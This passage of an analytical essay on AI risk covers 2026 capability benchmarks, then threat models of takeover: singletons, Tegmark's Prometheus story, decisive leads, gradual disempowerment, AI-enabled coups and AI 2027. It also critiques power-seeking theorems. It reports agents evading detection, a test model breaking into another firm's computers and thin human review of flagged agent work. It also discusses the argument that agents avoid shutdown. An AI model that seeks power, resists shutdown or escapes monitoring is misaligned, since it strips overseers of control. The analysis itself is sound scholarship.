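| Forecasting | Better models predict no further ahead than the best people | Models reliably predict events that the best people can't |
| Persuasion | Newer models change no more minds than skilled people do | Each generation changes more minds, even when people try to resist |
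| Laboratory work | Projects take as long as before, however good the advice | Projects need far fewer experiments and finish much sooner |

### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Epoch later corrected many errors and cut the set to 43. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

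The Riemann Hypothesis is a harder test because nobody had an answer to check the machine against. It states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The function is closely connected with how prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He directed the search towards promising approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. In the note announcing the proof, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

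Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

- The statement of the hypothesis was the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
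- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and not an easier one.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

These checks make an error very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean that it doubts the proof.

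The result is strong evidence that mathematics can be taken further than people had taken it in 167 years. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said before the verification, "I don't think any human was about to find this." Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* also quotes his belief that there will be simpler proofs. If so, people may have been closer to a solution than the 17 million lines suggest.

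It also shows that a machine can produce work too quickly, and in too great a quantity, for people to follow. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages an hour for 40 hours a week would need about six years to read them all. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the mathematics. But Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, thought the exchange Alpöge described showed AI working "more like a tool" and helped to dispel "this idea of the machine god".

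Only a year earlier, OpenAI researchers had announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions, which the keeper of a list of such problems had missed. It soon became clear that this mistake did not mark a limit on what AI could do.

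Mathematics is unusually favourable to machines because checking a proof needs no experiments. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also would not give anyone control over anything. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

### Unfamiliar games, forecasting and persuasion

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory. So AI had not reached its limit in March, and the September score depended heavily on the software around the model. But a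 test that people can complete perfectly can't measure how far machines could surpass them.

Forecasting is a better test of the argument from chaos. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs cups in which people and machines predict events over the next few months. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the cup for summer 2025, and an AI has since won one of these cups. These results show that a machine can compete with very good human forecasters, but not how much better it could become, because a competitor can win by a small margin or with some luck. They also don't show whether a machine could foresee the next twenty years, because the cups only cover the next few months. A more useful test would measure how many more weeks or months ahead a machine can forecast than the best people can, at the same accuracy.

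The evidence on persuasion more clearly suggests that there is room for machines to surpass human experts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This finding is compatible with Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. A canvasser only needs to find words that persuade more people than the usual ones do, without predicting exactly what any one person will do. Chaos often allows that kind of statistical prediction. Precise, lasting control over a particular person may still be impossible, and persuading someone to give money to charity is very different from persuading a general to hand over an army. But a machine seeking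 political power wouldn't need to control everyone if it could win over enough people.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, provides the best evidence for a bottleneck outside the machine. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain that too.

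So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, so a new trial might have a different result. The trial tested only what novices could do with advice, so it doesn't show what a machine could do with its own robots or with experienced scientists.

Even so, the result fits the arithmetic of the battery project. An AI can tell a beginner how to keep cells alive, but the beginner still has to learn to handle them without contaminating them. A mistake means growing new cells, which takes days however much the AI knows.

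## Could one system come to control the planet?

Superior intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine control of the planet. The fictional computer Colossus needed nuclear missiles to take control, and a machine without them would have to get its power some other way.

A system could control the planet without deciding everything that happens on it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land, but it could leave everything else alone. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine might rule this way while hardly anyone noticed it from day to day.

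A singleton doesn't have to be a machine, or bad. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would be one. Even a moral code could count, if people everywhere followed it and punished anyone who broke it.

Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, because people have organised themselves in ever larger groups, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nations and international bodies. The trend is less clear among nations, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up into separate states. Better surveillance technology would help a singleton to form, while better encryption would make it harder.

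If a bad singleton did form, people might never get rid of it, because no country would be outside its control. When one country has a terrible government today, its people can flee, other countries can invade, and a better-run neighbour can inspire a revolution.

### Five areas a ruler would have to control

| Area | What control would require | What stands in the way now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and networks | Enough chips to run on, in enough places that nobody could switch them all off | Companies and governments own the chips and can cut the power |
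| Money and firms | A large income, and companies to act through | Banks check their customers, regulators can break up companies, and courts can freeze assets |
| Information | The trust of most people, or the power to decide what they see | Rival media, encryption, and governments that want to control the news themselves |
| Energy and production | Power stations, mines and factories, with robots or willing workers to run them | Building takes years, supplies come from many countries, and workers can strike |
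| Armed force | The ability to defeat or deter every army | Many separate armies, nine countries with nuclear weapons, and people in the chain of command |

Machines have advanced furthest in the first area, breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software without human help. The company let selected partners use it to find and fix such flaws before the public release. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anyone who had kept such a model secret could have exploited those flaws instead of reporting them. But keeping control of a computer is much harder than breaking into it, because the owner can unplug it.

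Energy and production are harder to take over secretly, because power stations and data centres are enormous and people live near them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Even a highly intelligent AI would need planning permission to build such sites, unless it were already powerful enough to ignore the law.

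Armed force is probably the hardest area for one system to control. Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that they could retaliate even after losing a war at home. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This makes it harder to repeat the mistake that gave the fictional computer Colossus its power, which was putting it in charge of nuclear weapons, although a machine might still deceive the people who make those decisions.

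Success in one area helps in the others, since money buys computers and trusted news channels can win elections. But a system that dominated only one area would be more like a very rich company than a ruler. The payments company Ant Group had plenty of money, but the Chinese government controlled the police, and in November 2020 it stopped Ant from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history.

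### Tegmark's story of a quiet takeover

Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with the most detailed picture of one system gaining control in all five areas, which Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* reprints. A secretive group inside a technology company, the Omegas, has built an AI called Prometheus. It is worse than people at many things but very good at designing AI. The Omegas believe Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and they keep Prometheus in a room with no internet connection so it can't escape. Then they take over the world:

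1. They start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It finishes redesigning itself for the first time within an hour, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version far exceeds their expectations.
2. That night they use it to do small online jobs under thousands of false names. They spend the income on more rented computers and double their money every eight hours, until they are earning $1 million a day.
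3. They open an online channel for animated films and series that Prometheus makes. After three months it brings in more than $100 million a day.
4. Prometheus writes research reports, which the Omegas give to engineers who think that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Within two years the Omegas have the world's best computer hardware. They also secretly own companies selling new batteries, medicines and robots.
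5. They launch free news channels and win people's trust with excellent journalism. Then they use the channels to calm old conflicts and build support for tax cuts, smaller armies and open borders, all of which weaken governments.
6. Prometheus chooses candidates and helps them win elections around the world. An alliance funded by the Omegas' companies provides better schools and health care than governments do, and gradually becomes a world government.

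The Omegas choose films because they are much easier to check than computer games. Games would make money faster, but they are programs that run on other people's machines, and Prometheus might hide a way to escape inside one.

In Tegmark's account, people would go along with this because most of them get richer and nobody has to knowingly obey a machine. The poorest half of humanity had been earning only about 4 per cent of the world's income, so the Omegas can win them over by sharing a modest part of their profits.

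Several steps are doubtful. Companies now take weeks or months to train a new model, so redesigning one several times in a day would require big improvements that need hardly any training. Tegmark also speeds up the engineering by assuming that Prometheus "already had the next steps figured out", so engineers only have to learn and build what it has invented. Prometheus would have to get most of its new physics and medicine right without experiments, though many inventions in those fields would depend on facts nobody had yet measured.

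The secret would be hard to keep. Suppose there are 50 Omegas, and each has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving it away in any year. The chance that they all keep it for three years is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. This estimate leaves out the risk of discovery by tax inspectors, spies or the thousands of employees who might wonder where the films come from.

The Omegas also have no serious rival for years, although other companies have similar computers and could hire equally good researchers. Tegmark covers the governments that resist in one sentence, in which coups and uprisings remove them all, though some would presumably have nuclear weapons.

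At the end of the story, the Omegas rule the world and Prometheus still answers their questions. According to a critical review in New Left Review, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would sooner or later escape their control.

### How a lead turns into dominance

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, but might decide not to.

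A short lead can become decisive if progress gets fast enough. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and one is always four months behind the other. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2^(4/*d*) times as capable as its rival:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in four months | The leader is ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1 | 2 times |
| Month | 4 | 16 times |
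| Week | About 17 | About 130,000 times |

The trailing company is no slower than before. It will reach the leader's present level in four months, but by then the leader will be far beyond that level.

The calculation assumes the lead stays at four months. Faster progress might shorten the lead, because the rival can also use AI to work out what the leader did. If capability doubled every week but the rival was two weeks behind, the leader would be only 4 times as capable. But the leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its best model secret.

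People have argued for years about whether one project could get far enough ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could happen even without a sudden jump in technology. He also set out the opposing view, often credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that one project is very unlikely to invent more than the rest of the world combined. On this view, ideas spread through trade and theft, so rivals stay only slightly behind and can form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo soon decided that one of his key arguments was seriously flawed, and said so in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

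The belief that a lead in AI will be decisive could itself make the world more dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and he wants democracies to get it before China does. A government that believes this has reason to hurry. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that developers in a race may spend less on safety and refuse to wait for tests.

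But the same paper gives a reason to want someone to have a decisive advantage. If a new technology made it cheap and easy to destroy humanity, a power with a big enough lead could stop everyone else from using it. This is the earlier argument for a guardian, except that the guardian could be a government.

### Why a ratio of capability is not a ratio of power

A system 130,000 times as capable as its rival would not be 130,000 times as powerful, partly because the ratio depends on how you measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points more than GPT-5, a difference of roughly 5 per cent, since such models score around 150. But Cunningham and colleagues define capability in their calculations as the exponential of the score, which makes GPT-5.5 *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times as capable as GPT-5. Neither number measures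 how much more powerful OpenAI became.

Bottlenecks also limit what extra capability can achieve. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's models write code so quickly that human review has become the company's bottleneck. Writing code ten times faster would help very little until the reviewers caught up.

Power also depends on what other people can do in response. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with them to force it into a world government. But America had few bombs at first, and it would have had to occupy an enormous country afterwards. It also didn't want to rule the world. A machine might, but it would still have to keep control of whatever it conquered.

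A small lead in capability can sometimes be more dangerous than it looks. A share trader whose computer is a thousandth of a second faster than everyone else's can win nearly every race to buy. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that fairly small differences in technical skill between AI companies could lead to large differences in power. This is most likely in contests where the winner takes everything, such as finding a security flaw before the other side has fixed it.

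### Pace and rivalry in 2026

No company currently stays ahead for long. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 more times by July 2026, according to The Decoder. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's lasted just over three months.

Other comparisons also show a close race. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 22-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53 per cent of the time. The votes are weak evidence of which model would be better at designing its own successor, but they give no sign that any company is far ahead.

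The gap in AI capability is wider between countries than between companies. American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that wanted to keep dangerous abilities to itself would therefore have only a few months before others could use something similar.

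These figures cover models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before the public could, so a company's private lead may be longer than its public one.

Rivalry between companies is also less reassuring if progress speeds up. If the second-best company is seven weeks behind, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable when capability doubles every four months, but 128 times as capable when it doubles every week. Progress has already sped up once, with the best score on Epoch AI's index rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months, though one jump doesn't establish a new trend.

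In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much AI contributes to the company's research. The measure rates work from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without humans, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached that level in 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It didn't reach level 5 in any area.

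The rise is remarkable, even though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But if people still did the slowest parts, AI could do a quarter of the work without making the whole process much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, calls full self-improvement possible but "not inevitable".

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

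- The return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 per cent. They put this at about 1.
- The increase in research effort when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They put this at about 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

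To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that is right, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, compounded over the 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

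Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit, which would put the true figure below 9 per cent. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each point is growing, so the latest points may have had a much larger effect than the first. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

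Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily lead to endless acceleration either. If AI improved only one part of the process, progress would speed up until another part held it back. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed on that chip. AI might also become much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without getting much better at politics or running factories. Controlling the planet would require those skills too.

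### Drexler's services without a ruler

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the idea of a single machine in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, budget and amount of time. One might translate documents, another design chips, and a third check the designs for faults. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve very quickly without any one system improving itself. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, but none would have long-term plans for the world.

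Companies already sell AI for particular jobs, so Drexler's account partly describes the present. But customers also pay for agents that can work on long tasks with little supervision, because supervision is expensive. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. These agents are more independent than the services Drexler describes, although people still give them particular jobs.

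Having many AI systems doesn't help much if they cooperate against us. Drexler thought cooperation would be difficult for systems that differed from one another and had different tasks. It may be easier for copies of one model, so those copies should probably be counted as a single system. CBS News reports that AI agents can already work on their own and together, sometimes in ways that seem designed to avoid detection. Its example falls far short of control of the planet: a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

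### Losing control with nobody in charge

People could lose control even if no system ever took it. In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), Christiano described two ways this might happen. In one, people give AI systems goals they can measure, because those are the easiest to train for. A system meant to reduce crime might reduce *reported* crime by discouraging people from going to the police. The figures would look good, so people would find it harder and harder to notice the problem.

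In Christiano's other story, training accidentally produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well while people can replace them. Then a war or a large cyberattack causes many systems to fail together, and people can't regain control because they depend on the same kind of machines for everything else.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a similar idea in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that doesn't require any machine to seek power. They argue that governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all the work, a government could live off taxes on AI companies, much as some rulers live off oil, and pay less attention to what its citizens wanted. Companies run by people might have to copy those run by machines or go bankrupt. Everyone could have reason to go along with these changes, even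 if they saw the danger.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone having a lead in AI. Competition between equally matched companies makes a single ruler less likely, but it could make gradual disempowerment more likely.

People already review only a small share of some AI agents' work. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks, and people look at about 50 of the most serious, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. That may be the best use of a few people's time, but if the automated checks missed a new kind of problem, people might never see it.

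Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how well people can defend themselves while they still have votes and property. A country could tax AI companies and share out the money before its citizens became economically useless, and it would probably have years to do it. But this wouldn't protect people whose government already ignores them, and even a good law would help only while the people enforcing it still answered to voters.

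### A few people and an obedient machine

Obedient AI would not seize power for itself, but it could help a person do so. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers refused to storm the parliament. A dictator needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and any of them might refuse. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing those people with machines that obey.

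One danger is that a head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to the leader personally. Another is that someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would remain when other organisations used them. A third is that a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar warning when he criticised AI companies in September 2026. He wrote in a post quoted by CBS News that even if the companies learned to control superintelligent machines, the machines would be "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people".

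Davidson and his colleagues want companies to make AI obey the law rather than whoever is in charge. They also want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and several groups to have access to the most powerful models. These measures would help protect a country from its own leaders, but they would do less to prevent one country from dominating the others, because an army of machines could obey all of its own country's laws while invading another country.

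### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, includes both a machine that takes over and one that obeys a few people. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The story has two endings, depending on how a small committee of company leaders and government officials decides to respond.

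| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| What the committee decides | To keep using Agent-4, because China is close behind | To restrict Agent-4, then replace it with models whose reasoning people can read |
| What the AI wants | Its own goals, which it passes on to its successor | What the committee wants |
| How the rivalry with China ends | The American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate and create a joint successor | The American AI makes a deal with China's AI, which betrays its own government |
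| Who has control by 2030 | The joint successor, which kills nearly everyone | At first the committee, and later a world government under strong American influence |

Both endings leave one dominant power, even though two countries start almost level. In the race ending, the two machines find it more useful to cooperate with each other than with us, so having a rival doesn't protect anyone. The slowdown ending is much better for most people, but it depends on a handful of people using enormous power fairly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't recommend it as a plan.

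The story in *AI 2027* depends on AI research accelerating dramatically within months, which Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggests wasn't happening by September 2026. Its slowdown ending also depends on researchers solving alignment in a few months, after years in which nobody had managed it. The scenario is more useful for showing how much could depend on one decision than for predicting when someone will have to make it.

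### What would favour one ruler, many or none

In the table below, "one ruler" could be a machine or a few people with an obedient machine. "Many" means several governments, companies or AIs can restrain one another. "None" means people have lost control but nobody else has taken it.

| What to watch | One ruler | Many | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between the best AI and its rivals | Grows, even as rivals speed up | Stays too small to be decisive | Stays small, and competition forces everyone to automate |
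| AI research | One company's AI starts a self-sustaining acceleration that others can't copy | Several companies accelerate together, or nobody does | Many companies' AIs do research that people no longer understand |
| Armies and governments | Depend on one system or obey one small group | Use different systems and keep people in command | Use many systems, and officials can't explain or reverse their decisions |
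| After a serious failure | Nobody can stop the system responsible | A government or rival stops it | People agree that it should stop but can't manage without it |

The public evidence on the first row currently favours many rulers, because companies often overtake one another. But outsiders can't see how good a company's unreleased models are, or how much those models speed up its research. Anthropic says it will keep publishing its measure of AI-led work, and plans to let independent evaluators monitor its main figures. Other companies would have to do the same before outsiders could tell whether one company was getting far ahead of the others.

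## Would its goals differ from ours, and how much would that matter?

If one system came to control the planet, people's lives would depend on its goals. Pessimists say that engineers can't reliably choose a machine's goals, and that almost any goal they didn't choose would give it reason to take power from us. Their critics think the theory behind this is weaker than it looks and that evidence from today's AI systems partly contradicts it. Some also think that a machine with very different goals might leave us alone, because it would give up so little by doing so.

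### What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples that most goals give a machine reason to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized part of that claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They model the world as a finite set of states, each of which gives the agent a fixed reward. At every step the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that gets as much reward as possible.

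Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden, and cares only about where it ends up permanently. The three outcomes give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Being switched off gives the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best by avoiding the off switch. If there were 99 other outcomes, being switched off would be best in only 1 per cent of the possible orders.

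Turner and colleagues prove a general version that considers every way of arranging a given set of rewards among the states. If one choice offers a copy of all the long-run options that another offers, and perhaps more, it is optimal in at least as many of these arrangements, subject to some conditions on how the options overlap. Being switched off offers only one option, so staying on is better in most arrangements. In Pac-Man, for example, it is usually best to avoid the ghosts even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

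They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places to stay has 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. An agent with *n* such places within one step has *n*/(*n* + 1).

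The proof covers agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say nobody yet understands when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from others.

### From "useful" to "likely"

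The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that very little follows about real machines from theorems about power-seeking. He first made the case in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and extended it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In the later paper, he points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Pessimists would have to show that many kinds of machine would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost it, and he finds no good argument for that.

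This describes the gap fairly, but the bank example doesn't close it. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has values that protect other people, and the two sides disagree about whether the machine would have such values.

His objection to counting arrangements of rewards is stronger. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. In the example of the kitchen and the garden, adding 97 ways of counting sheep would make a harmless ending best in 98 arrangements out of 100. It is much more plausible that we can learn hardly anything from the number of states about what a real machine will want than that we can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland.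 We therefore can't use the theorem to estimate the probability that a machine will resist us.

Thorstad adds that a value may be mathematically possible for a machine without being one it could easily have acquired. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A mathematician can swap the values he assigns to those two acts on paper, but that doesn't show that Thorstad nearly became a robber. How easily a machine could have ended up with bad values depends on how it learns its values, which the theorem leaves out.

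Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, concedes more to the pessimists but still finds little support for their view. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he assumes that a superintelligent machine's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, then works out what it would rationally choose. He finds that it would be equally likely to prefer either of two options, but that with three or more it would be biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later.

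The first bias, towards actions that leave less to chance, is the least obvious. An action with one certain result might be the best or the worst option by the machine's goals. An action with many possible results mixes good and bad ones, so it is rarely either. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three options have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen, so the bias is small. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over the world first, because that would delay the milk.

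But one of Gallow's results is alarming. He proves that if a machine with random desires has *n* options, it has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one. If it has four options and one is to get rid of humanity, the chance that it chooses that one is at least one in eight, even without any special tendency to seek power. Random desires would therefore be extremely dangerous whether or not most goals lead to the same means. Gallow's work removes one reason to expect a catastrophe, but that isn't much comfort without a reason to think that the machine's desires won't be random.

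In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that nobody can say which means serve most goals without first saying what it means to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that the existing accounts support the frightening conclusion. If raising the chance of success by a trillionth counts as promoting a goal, almost everything promotes almost every goal, and we can't infer that a machine would pursue any of those things.

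### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligent machine might escape our control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They deny that the two claims together show a danger, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first claim it means general ability like a person's, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while in the second it means only skill at reaching a goal that somebody has supplied.

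A chess program has the second kind but is no threat, because it calculates only what happens on the board. A program that realised it could play better by taking over the world's electricity would be considering its situation beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program would never also question its goal. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that, in the pessimists' account, can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

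The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives a good answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He says the program could consider both thoughts but would reject the second, because its only standard for judging what is more important is winning at Go. Such a machine would change its goal only in unusual cases. For example, a stronger machine might offer 10¹⁷ paperclips to a machine whose goal is paperclips if it lets its goal be changed, and threaten to destroy it if it refuses.

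His answer works for a machine with a single clear goal. People revise their aims partly because they have several that conflict. Engineers don't write one fixed goal into today's systems, so a future machine might also have conflicting goals and revise them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, even a perfectly rational machine might let its goals drift. That would make its future goals harder to predict and wouldn't necessarily make them better for people.

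Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also milder than it first appears, because they accept that AI with only the second kind of intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Would a wise enough mind be moral?

A more hopeful version of this objection, which some successionists share, is that a wise enough machine would discover what is right and do it. For that to happen, moral truths would have to exist, the machine would have to learn them and be motivated by them, and they would have to favour keeping us alive. Häggström notes that philosophers dispute the first three claims. If each of the four has a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent.

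Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. If it is, a perfectly moral machine would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be much too inefficient at producing pleasure to keep. He suggested letting the machine have almost the whole accessible universe while people kept the Milky Way. But a machine that fully followed this morality would convert our galaxy too, so people could be sure of keeping it only if they had designed the machine to compromise.

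Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting a possibility between "any goal is stable" and "every wise mind becomes good". A machine that kept revising its goals might settle into one of a few stable sets, much as rain falling anywhere on a mountain range ends up in one of a few rivers. Engineers then wouldn't need to specify its goals exactly, but they would have to give it starting goals that lead to an acceptable set.

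### Machines that people build and teach

Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, thinks that discussing possible minds misses the point. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, he noted that thermodynamics allows your head, in principle, to reassemble itself as a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody worries about this because it is fantastically unlikely. He thinks that many combinations of great intelligence and silly goals may be equally unlikely, and that Bostrom shows doom to be possible but writes as if it were probable. The minds we get will come from systems that people design, teach and live with, so they won't be a random draw from all possible minds.

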